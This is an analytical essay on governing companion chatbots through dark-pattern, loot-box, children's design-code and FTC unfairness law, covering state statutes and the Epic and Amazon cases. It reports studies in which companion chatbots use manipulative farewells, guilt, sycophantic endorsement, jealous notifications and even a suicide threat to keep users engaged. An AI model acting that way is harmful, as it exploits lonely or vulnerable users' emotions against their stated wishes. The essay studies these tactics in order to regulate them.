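# What the regulation of manipulative digital design teaches about governing companion chatbots

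## Companion chatbots and the three kinds of design law

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The relationship may be a friendship, a romance, a mentorship or something closer to therapy. A role-play chatbot is a companion chatbot that speaks as a fictional, historical or user-made character. Two well-known examples of companion chatbots are Replika, which gives each user a single companion, and Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users have written. A companion chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users.

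The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). Estimates of how many people use them vary considerably. The same paper cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. *Companion chatbots* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that roughly half of teenagers had used one and 24% did so at least weekly. The surveys probably counted different products, and lawmakers have also had trouble deciding which products to count.

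### How the product works

Most companion apps combine a persona, a memory, notifications and a subscription. They introduce the persona first. Replika, for example, opens with a long survey about the user's desires and mental health, then shows the companion as an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. Memory gives the persona continuity because the operator stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. Some apps make this memory visible to the user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes an app called Nika AI whose companion writes a journal entry about the user, feelings included, once a conversation passes fifty exchanges.

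The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before a vote, describes chatbots that send notifications such as "I miss you" to bring back users who have gone quiet. It also puts the typical price of more control over the companion's looks, traits and voice at $10 to $20 a month. Replika charges for some relationship types, including partner and spouse. Linky, one of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined, adds daily tasks and slot-machine mini-games.

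These parts reinforce one another. A user who has spent months building a persona with a shared history cannot take it to a competitor, and the operator can charge for the next stage of the relationship. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) notes that these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so engagement directly increases revenue. That gives operators a motive to use tactics such as the manipulative farewell, a message that pressures a user who has said goodbye to stay. This motive does not prove that an operator designed any particular message, though, and users do benefit from the apps. The Assembly committee's analysis lists comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgment, and cites research suggesting that many users are well aware they are talking to a machine.

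### Dedicated apps and general assistants

People also use general assistants such as ChatGPT as companions. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) sorts the 14 platforms its interviewees mentioned into six companion platforms, three role-play platforms and five general-purpose models. One interviewee in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) wrote romances with DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model, in conversations of up to about 1,000 turns. Another used DeepSeek and a second Chinese assistant, Doubao, for venting and personal advice as well as ordinary tasks.

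Interviews like these show that the practice exists but provide little evidence of how common it is. The analysis of SB 243 cites a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset used it as a companion, though that subset reported more loneliness and less social contact. Even a small subset of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people, since Rauh and colleagues put its audience at over 800 million a week in 2025. A law confined to dedicated companion apps would miss everyone who uses ChatGPT this way, but a law that covers every assistant would impose companion duties on software that most people use for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

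### Three bodies of law

Regulators dealt with manipulative products long before companion chatbots appeared, and three parts of that experience bear on them.

Dark-pattern law covers interface design choices that substantially impair a user's ability to decide freely, such as a hidden cancel button. California's privacy statute defines dark patterns similarly, by an interface's "substantial effect" on autonomy, decision-making or choice. Chen and Hiniker describe an everyday example from dating apps, where teaser notifications telling people that someone liked them drew them back to the app or into a paid subscription. Match Group, a dating-app company that used the practice, is now under a permanent order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

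Loot-box rules cover paid game items whose contents depend on a random draw. Someone playing a football game, for instance, buys a pack of players without knowing who is in it, and may buy many more in the hope of getting one star. The legal question is usually whether this is gambling, which in most countries depends on whether the player stakes something of value on chance for a prize that also has value. Where it is, existing gambling law applies. Elsewhere, governments have tried lighter measures, such as making publishers disclose the odds.

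A children's design code is a set of legal standards requiring online services to design for children's interests, mainly through risk assessments and protective defaults. For example, a video app might have to make a 13-year-old's account private and keep location sharing off by default, so that the child is protected without having to change any settings. The United Kingdom's Children's Code is the best-known example. California applied this approach to chatbots in Adam's Law, a September 2026 statute. Its default settings for children include turning off the chatbot's memory of past conversations (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

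### Who enforces what

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to hand over information about how they test companion chatbots, make money from them and limit harm to children, according to the law firm ZwillGen's commentary *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025).

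State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer protection statutes and, increasingly, laws written for chatbots. New York's 2025 companion law lets its attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025). Attorneys general also act together, as when eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

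Injured people can sue under general injury law, and also under a particular statute if it gives them that right, known as a private right of action. California's 2025 chatbot law does, and it lets them recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Mitrani notes in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that New York's 2025 law has no explicit private right of action. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the California provision, arguing that a glitch that delayed one required notice could lead to a lawsuit and that a single public body should enforce the law instead. But a public office can pursue only a few cases at a time.

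Europe divides enforcement differently. National consumer authorities enforce the rules on unfair commercial practices. The European Commission and national regulators enforce the Digital Services Act, the European Union's statute on online platforms, which separately prohibits manipulative interfaces. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, which applies to companion chatbots because they rely on storing what users confide. In the United Kingdom, the data protection regulator also enforces the Children's Code.

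### Three questions for judging a legal tool

A legal tool can fail at several points between the statute book and the product, so three questions apply to each one.

A rule should identify what it forbids clearly enough that a designer and a judge would reach roughly the same answer about a given product. "Cancelling must take no more steps than signing up" comes close to that standard, while "Do not exploit loneliness" falls far short.

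Manipulative designs differ in how easily an enforcer can detect them. Anyone can photograph a misleading button. The odds inside a loot box are stored on the publisher's servers, and a player cannot work them out from a few purchases. A chatbot's messages appear in private conversations.

Some sanctions change the product more directly than others. If a fine is smaller than the revenue from a practice, a company may treat it as a running cost. An order to rebuild the cancellation process, as in the Match Group case, requires a change to the design itself. Some chatbot laws go further on paper. Levy reports that the penalties under New York's newest statute could include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data.

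A rule can be simple to define and check and still achieve little. For example, a rule requiring chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine may leave everything else about the product unchanged.

### Fixed screens and generated words

The older tools were developed for things an inspector can see. Rauh and colleagues show that inspection works well for the visible parts of a companion app. They followed a script through five apps, from first opening to cancelling a paid subscription, and recorded what appeared. For the later stages, two researchers annotated each app independently. In one category, misleading or withheld information, they logged 87 instances and disagreed about four. A regulator could repeat this with a few phones and a budget for subscriptions. Rauh and colleagues chose to focus on the interface and leave the dynamics of conversation aside.

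Chen and Hiniker studied the conversations, which required a different method. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed users into talking longer and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the study cannot show how often such things happen. It does show that the evidence is in individual users' conversations. An inspector who installed the same app might never see that threat, because the system generates its words for each user in response to everything that user has said before.

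Context also changes what a message means. In *Before Bringing It Up*, one interviewee praised a chatbot for asking whether a batch of jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet. Another participant, using similar products, reported upsetting uses of memory every three or four days. The jasmine question is pleasant in the middle of a chat, but sent to someone who has just tried to leave, it could be a way to keep them talking. A rule that bans specific sentences couldn't distinguish between these uses.

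It is also unclear whether dark-pattern law covers conversation, since definitions like California's refer to a "user interface". In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, which the Assembly committee quotes, 42 attorneys general took the position that it does, describing sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.) Courts are not bound by the attorneys general's view.

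The contrast between screens and words has limits. Ordinary websites also vary what they show to different people, and much of a companion product is a fixed design, including the price page, the cancellation process, the timing of notifications and the default setting for memory. Even the generated words depend on training choices and persona instructions, which an enforcer can ask for if it has the power to demand documents.

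### Two definitions, and whether ChatGPT meets them

A statute must define the products it covers before its rules can apply to them. New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and its definition is in *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025). California's definition is in *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), better known as SB 243, whose main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. Both laws require disclosures and suicide-prevention protocols, but their definitions of the product differ.

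| | New York, 2025 law | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Central test | Design: the system simulates a sustained human or humanlike relationship | Capability: the system can meet a user's social needs |
| Features | All of these: keeps information from earlier sessions; asks unprompted questions about emotions; keeps up a dialogue on personal matters | Adaptive, humanlike replies; humanlike traits; ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions |
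| Exclusions | Customer service bots; internal business tools; systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance | Bots with no use beyond serving customers, running a business, productivity work, in-house research or technical help; characters in video games that cannot leave the subject of the game; simple stand-alone voice assistants |

ChatGPT very probably falls within California's definition of a companion chatbot. Before the vote, TechNet complained that the wording still covered general-purpose models, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting a social need. Legislators kept the capability test anyway. ZwillGen concluded that the enacted law presumably covers most general-purpose models, since a user can prompt almost any of them into humanlike talk. The productivity exclusion does not help OpenAI, because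 people do not use ChatGPT only for productivity.

The phrase "across multiple interactions" is open to interpretation. ZwillGen's 2025 commentary treated an extended back-and-forth as enough, while Eichen and Leong, writing for the same firm a year later, read the definition as requiring recall of past interactions. ChatGPT meets both readings because it can recall earlier chats, but a chatbot with no memory might fall outside the definition under the stricter one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) expected continuing uncertainty for general-purpose products. By July 2026, however, the Assembly committee had stated that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots, and Adam's Law keeps the same definition.

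It is much less certain that New York's 2025 law covers ChatGPT. ChatGPT retains information and will discuss personal matters at length, but whether it asks unprompted questions about feelings is a question of fact whose answer could change with a model update. OpenAI could also invoke the exclusion for systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research, although the Assembly committee notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend". Morrison Foerster wrote that the New York and California statutes regulate substantially the same category of systems. That seems right for Replika but doubtful for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has a credible defence in New York and hardly any in California.

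Other states have added variations. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve companion bot laws by September 2026. Most cover only humanlike bots that sustain relationships, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language about simulating human conversation.

New York has since moved in that direction for children. The bill behind its October 2026 law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses through a natural language interface. It still exempts research and efficiency tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, as ChatGPT can. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 and leaves the 2025 law in place, so ChatGPT may then count as a companion in New York for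 a 17-year-old user but not for an 18-year-old.

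## How companion apps keep users talking

Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app, much as they would to a person. These goodbyes are useful for studying manipulation because they show that the user has decided to leave. A message that then keeps the user talking works against a wish they have just stated. Their paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examines that moment through an audit of existing apps and three preregistered experiments, for which the researchers filed their analysis plans in advance.

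### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

The audit covered PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a mental-wellness app. An OpenAI model simulated the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They started a new profile or conversation each time so that no history carried over. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people coded each one.

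The apps other than Flourish gave 1,000 replies, and 374 of them (37.4%, the headline rate) contained at least one manipulative tactic. Some accounts of the study give 43%, a figure replaced in the later version. Accounts also differ on the number of apps because the average leaves out Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the rate to about 31%. In the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than his team had expected.

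The rate varied widely by app: 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in the first experiment. The table gives the results of the sorting and the experiment.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent after goodbye | Average messages sent after goodbye |
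|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
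| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

The audit's shares are percentages of the manipulative replies, and they add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. Appeals to emotional neglect made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

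### Curiosity, anger and good manners

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random, five manipulative and one neutral. They could leave at once, using a prominent button, or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one.

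The widely quoted 14-fold increase refers to the number of messages, and only after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is so large partly because hardly anyone kept writing after a neutral goodbye. The same reply kept people in the conversation a little over 80 seconds longer. That could add up if an app used it at the end of every session, but the experiment followed each person for only one conversation.

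Participants then rated how the reply had made them feel, and the researchers tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for it after the fear-of-missing-out reply, presumably because people wanted to hear the one more thing. Anger accounted for extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for extra time. People sent a quick complaint or correction and left. Enjoyment accounted for none of the extra engagement, which weakens the defence that users stay because they like the product.

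A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The tactic worked equally well after both, so it doesn't depend on an established relationship. After the longer conversation, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 with the tactic and 52 without it, while enjoyment was about 57 in both groups. People who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment, so the two feelings are hard to separate in any one person. The main evidence that enjoyment doesn't explain the tactic's effect is that the tactic did not raise it.

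Politeness also seems to have kept people talking, although the rating scales did not measure it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered courteously. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough" and told it to take care of itself.

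Guilt had no measurable effect in the 15-minute experiment, as the researchers had expected for a brief chat with a stranger. Chen and Hiniker's interviews with young adults suggest that it may have more effect in longer relationships. One woman had decided to delete her companion app after an exam, and said the farewell conversation made her second-guess everything. Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did.

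### Why the subtler messages escape a backlash

A third experiment measured the risk to the operator. In it, 1,137 adults saw a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the neutral goodbye scored 46. Coercive restraint scored 74 and emotional neglect 70. Participants also thought the company more deserving of a lawsuit after those two replies. Fear of missing out scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral goodbye, although it had been by far the most effective tactic in the first experiment.

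The likely explanation is tone. A character that grabs the user's arm is openly hostile, and a plea not to be abandoned sounds needy, but a friend might say "one more thing" at the door. De Freitas said in an interview with Karpas (*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, 2026) that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation.

That goes slightly further than his data. When asked, participants rated every manipulative reply, including the fear-of-missing-out reply, as more manipulative than the neutral one. They could recognise the fear-of-missing-out reply as manipulative when they read it on a page, but they did not hold it against the company. This does not show whether they would have noticed it in the middle of a conversation.

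Recognising manipulation may help users resist it somewhat. According to a 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that warn users about manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

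Complaints are an unreliable guide for regulators because users will probably report a character that refused to let them leave but overlook one that promised to tell them a secret. Operators also have a commercial reason to drop the crude tactics and keep the subtle ones.

### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

Farewells are a small part of what keeps people using these apps. Rauh and colleagues used the scripted walk-through described earlier to study the rest of the app. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they tested each app as a new user, then as an established free user, then as a paying one. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived.

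Besides misleading or withheld information, the annotators logged 100 instances of skewed or restricted choices. Just over half of these involved lopsided presentation, such as a large subscribe button beside a tiny "X". A catch-all category contained another 89 possible dark patterns. The annotators disagreed about 12% of those, twice their average rate, often because they could not tell dark patterns from ordinary marketing. One disputed case was a character thanking the user for a purchase.

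Many of the sales tactics relied on the user's relationship with the companion. Paradot announced that the companion was forming memories of the user, then asked for payment when the user tried to see them. Replika showed the companion in the background of its subscription screens and had it react warmly when the user bought things for it. Three of the apps gave the relationship a level, and a higher level could unlock more "intimacy".

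The researchers also told each app's character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's and Linky's characters asked them to explain themselves. HiWaifu's character mildly reproached them and walked away. Paradot sent a picture of its character with a blank expression. This is only an illustration because it is based on one message per app, but it fits the results of the larger audit.

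The counts do not show which app is worst, because annotators have more to record in an app with more screens. They also cover only a new user's experience, so they may miss tactics that appear only after weeks of use.

### Old tactics and new ones

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) wrote *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit. Their report covers general assistants as well as companion apps. They collected dark patterns that researchers had already described in other technologies, kept the ones that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. Their list has 37 patterns in five categories. Some of the older counterparts in the table come from the report, and others are obvious comparisons.

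| Category | Example in a chatbot | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Meta AI promises to keep a user's secret, although company staff may have access to chats | Default settings that share personal data |
| Informationally misleading design | Replika's welcome screen promises a companion that "truly cares" | False product claims |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | ChatGPT ends an answer with a teaser for the next one | Infinite scrolling |
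| False social and emotional connection | A companion expresses disappointment when the user wants to leave | Buttons worded to make people feel guilty for declining |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Replika sends a blurred "romantic selfie" that a free user cannot open | Teasers in free games |

The list describes what chatbots can do but gives little sense of how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues report no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments, for example, and had not seen a chatbot charge users to avoid losing their memories. Some entries are also very broad. The examples of dark patterns include ChatGPT and Claude asking for room dimensions after a question about furniture. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful, and a designer would struggle to follow a rule that treated them as suspect.

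Chatbots obstruct exits, sell upgrades and extract data in ways that have clear counterparts in older interfaces. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, the button to keep chatting is large and black, while the option to stop is small text reading "This was helpful". Turning off Linky's suggestive notifications requires changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky also suggests that users disable their VPN, a tool that hides their location.

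Chatbots' claims to have feelings, their sycophancy and their memory of what users confide fit the older categories less well. Karpas points to a precedent for the claimed feelings in the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. But the toy could not respond to anything its owner said. When one of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees complained to his companion that he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) links this kind of apparent emotional stake to dependency, citing an appeal to "the love that we shared".

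Advertising has always flattered people, but companion chatbots can also endorse an individual's decisions, which advertising could not do. One interviewee told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust it more and seek its judgement more often. Another said she could rely on hers to take her side against her boyfriend.

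Companion apps store what users confide in them, much as shops have long recorded what customers buy. One woman's companion recalled a small detail from days earlier, which she took as a sign that it genuinely cared. Another woman had told her companion about her real-life boyfriend. While she was in his city, the app sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming "I could be better."

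Not every reply pushed users to stay. When one woman said she wanted to go out and talk to people, her companion agreed that going out might be good for her, then added that she would always have her companion. Regulators writing a rule on isolating users would need to decide whether it covers remarks like the one the companion added.

### Designed, learned or prompted

It is unclear where this behaviour comes from. An operator might instruct the chatbot to discourage users from leaving, training might produce it unintentionally, or users might invite it through the characters they create and choose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open both the cause and whether designers know how common manipulative farewells are.

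The evidence of deliberate design is strongest in the fixed parts of the app, because somebody decided to build relationship levels and to put the companion on the payment screen. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of humanlike presentation: 67 in the interface, 84 in generated text or images, and 20 in which they could not separate the two sources.

The best evidence that generated text reflects an app's design is the difference between apps. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts, so a companion can evidently say goodbye without them. Joshi and colleagues also treat differences between platforms as a sign that design choices matter. However, the audit did not test every app the same way. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random from the screen, whereas on Replika they created new profiles. Who wrote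 the characters may therefore explain some of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, since Character.AI had a lower rate of manipulative farewells than Replika.

Training is a plausible source of such behaviour, especially sycophancy. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and people may prefer answers that agree with them. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that this method can lead a model to recommend products more favourably than its internal assessment supports. They add that developers can tune a model for engagement, and that attempts to train out a behaviour sometimes fail. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees told her companion that she disliked how it turned every topic to sex, and argued with it, but the behaviour continued. Her own prompting is an unlikely cause, but either training or a hidden instruction from the operator could explain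 it.

Users clearly cause some of this behavior. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character, based on a figure in a book who had a mental illness. The woman who dated him did not know the book, and she was frightened by traits that someone else had chosen. Linky offers a category of "yandere" characters, an anime type whose love is possessive and sometimes violent. A user who picks one has asked for jealousy, but the operator created the category.

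User prompting cannot explain most of the manipulative farewells, though. The audit used fresh conversations with only four exchanges before the goodbye, and Rauh and colleagues customised their characters as little as each app allowed. The remaining possible explanations are the operator's instructions, the characters the operator promotes and the model's training. Outside researchers cannot separate the effects of these three by reading replies.

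Rauh and colleagues avoid the question of the designer's intent by using a definition of dark patterns that ignores it. An enforcer who had to prove intent would need the operator's internal records, especially the results of any tests comparing messages by how long users stayed. If the operator ran such a test and kept the farewell that held users longest, it would have chosen that farewell even if no employee wrote it.

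## Deception and unfairness law applied to dark patterns

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gets its main power from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair practices in most industries. A narrower statute covers online subscriptions. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead or harm anyone, but internal company records have still been central to American dark-pattern cases.

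### The elements of deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. The agency must first identify a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it doesn't need to show that anyone was actually misled. A layout can mislead as easily as a sentence, for instance if a button marked "Continue" starts a paid subscription.

The FTC then takes the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. When a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or seriously ill people, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. If an operator advertises a companion chatbot to lonely people, the FTC might therefore judge the operator's claims by how a reasonable lonely person would understand them.

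Finally, the misleading point must be material, meaning it is likely to affect people's decisions or behavior regarding the product. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material.

Suppose a companion chatbot tells a user that it has missed her all day. The statement is false in any ordinary sense, and it may well affect whether she keeps talking. But many users know that a machine writes the messages, so the operator can argue that no reasonable person takes the statement literally.

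### The elements of unfairness

Congress wrote the unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994, drawing on the agency's 1980 policy statement. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury. This usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and a small loss to many people is enough. The 1980 statement excludes emotional harm in ordinary cases. A footnote allows for possible exceptions in extreme cases with a clear tangible injury, and compares them to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

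The injury must also be one that consumers could not reasonably avoid. Courts ask whether people had reason to expect the harm and a way to avoid it. The FTC then weighs the injury against the benefits to consumers and competition. For example, one-click purchasing causes some accidental purchases, but it also saves time for people who meant to buy.

A company can act unfairly without deceiving anyone, because the unfairness test does not depend on what anyone believed. Unfairness law is therefore a better candidate than deception law for dealing with emotional pressure.

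### ROSCA

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) applies to online sales with a "negative option". AGG's *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes this as an arrangement in which the seller treats a customer's silence or failure to cancel as acceptance of further charges. Common examples are free trials that turn into paid plans and subscriptions that renew automatically.

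ROSCA requires sellers to disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The statute does not define "simple", so companies and the FTC have argued over how many screens a cancellation process can have.

In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its usual route to federal court to recover consumers' money for Section 5 violations. ROSCA gives the agency another way to obtain refunds and also allows civil penalties, which Section 5 does not provide for a first offence.

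### Epic Games and the purchase button

Epic Games makes *Fortnite*, a free game that earns money by selling costumes and other items. According to the FTC's December 2022 complaint, a player could buy an item with one press of a button, and the button's function changed from screen to screen. Players bought things while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018, children could also buy the game's currency on a parent's saved card without any action by the parent.

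Epic had received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, and some employees had raised concerns. The FTC's complaint also describes a designer who put the refund option where players would struggle to find it. He reported that no one in a round of user testing had found it, and a superior told him to leave it there.

The FTC treated Epic's charges as unfair. Players lost money, they could not reasonably avoid purchases they did not know they were making, and the benefit of a faster checkout was small by comparison. In a second unfairness count, the agency objected that Epic had locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card company, cutting them off from everything they had already bought.

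Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The order prohibits it from charging players without their affirmative consent and from locking accounts over disputed charges. Epic also added a button that players must hold down to buy, along with a way to cancel a purchase immediately.

### Amazon Prime and the "Iliad"

Amazon's internal name for its Prime cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Customers could join Prime in one or two clicks, but the FTC alleged in a June 2023 complaint that cancelling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. The agency also objected to the sign-up screens, where the button to buy something without joining Prime was hard to find.

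One employee wrote that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer", and another described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" in writing. According to the FTC, executives slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because those changes would have reduced revenue.

The FTC brought one unfairness count against Amazon for charging people without consent, and one count for each of ROSCA's three duties, which cover disclosure, consent and cancellation. In September 2025, shortly before trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure duty by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. The jury would have decided on consent and cancellation, but Amazon settled within days of the trial's opening.

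Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. The order requires it to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to make cancelling as easy as signing up.

Amazon simplified the Iliad, its process for cancelling Prime in the US, in April 2023, while under investigation. Its European customers had been able to cancel in two clicks since July 2022, after consumer groups complained and the European Commission intervened. Amazon evidently could have offered Americans a simpler process nine months sooner.

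### Why "click to cancel" failed

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general rule, known as "click to cancel", so that it would not have to argue about what "simple" means in every case. The rule would have covered negative options in all media and, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), set detailed requirements for disclosure, consent and cancellation.

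The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions took effect. The FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency skipped this analysis because it first estimated a smaller effect, and it still did not publish one after an administrative judge found that the effect would exceed the threshold. The court did not decide whether the FTC could require easy cancellation.

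Some critics also objected to the rule's substance. Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) argues that the rule would have extended civil penalties to misrepresentations unrelated to the subscription terms.

The ruling brought back the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as book-of-the-month clubs, as Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains. The FTC started again in March 2026 with a notice that contained no draft text. Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC asked in the notice whether a new rule is necessary. Comments closed on April 14, according to *FTC Seek Comments on Negative Option Rule ANPRM* (2026) on the regulatory tracker congress.wiki. The FTC does not appear to have proposed a rule since.

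In the meantime, enforcement continues under ROSCA, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and state renewal laws, which National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists as the remaining tools. In August 2026, the FTC settled one ROSCA case for $2.1 million and filed another, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026).

The FTC's 2023 proposal for the rule would have barred sellers from giving a cancelling customer reasons to stay unless the customer first agreed to hear them. This provision, which the agency dropped from the final version, would have come close to regulating manipulative farewells.

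### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's counterpart to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It prohibits misleading actions and omissions, and "aggressive" practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to push consumers into a transaction they would not otherwise have made. It also blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not need to prove any effect on consumers.

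Several entries on that list concern emotional or social pressure. A seller may not tell customers that his job is in jeopardy if they don't buy, even if that is true. He also may not ignore a customer's request to leave their home. A companion chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" might call for a similar ban, but these rules were written with salesmen in mind.

National authorities have applied the directive to games. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic about €1.1 million over *Fortnite*, partly for messages that urged children to buy and for misleading countdown timers.

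Article 25 of the Digital Services Act separately prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies even when no purchase is involved, but it has two large exclusions. It does not apply to practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, and it applies only to online platforms, meaning services that store users' content and make it available to the public. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes these exclusions as a deliberate gap.

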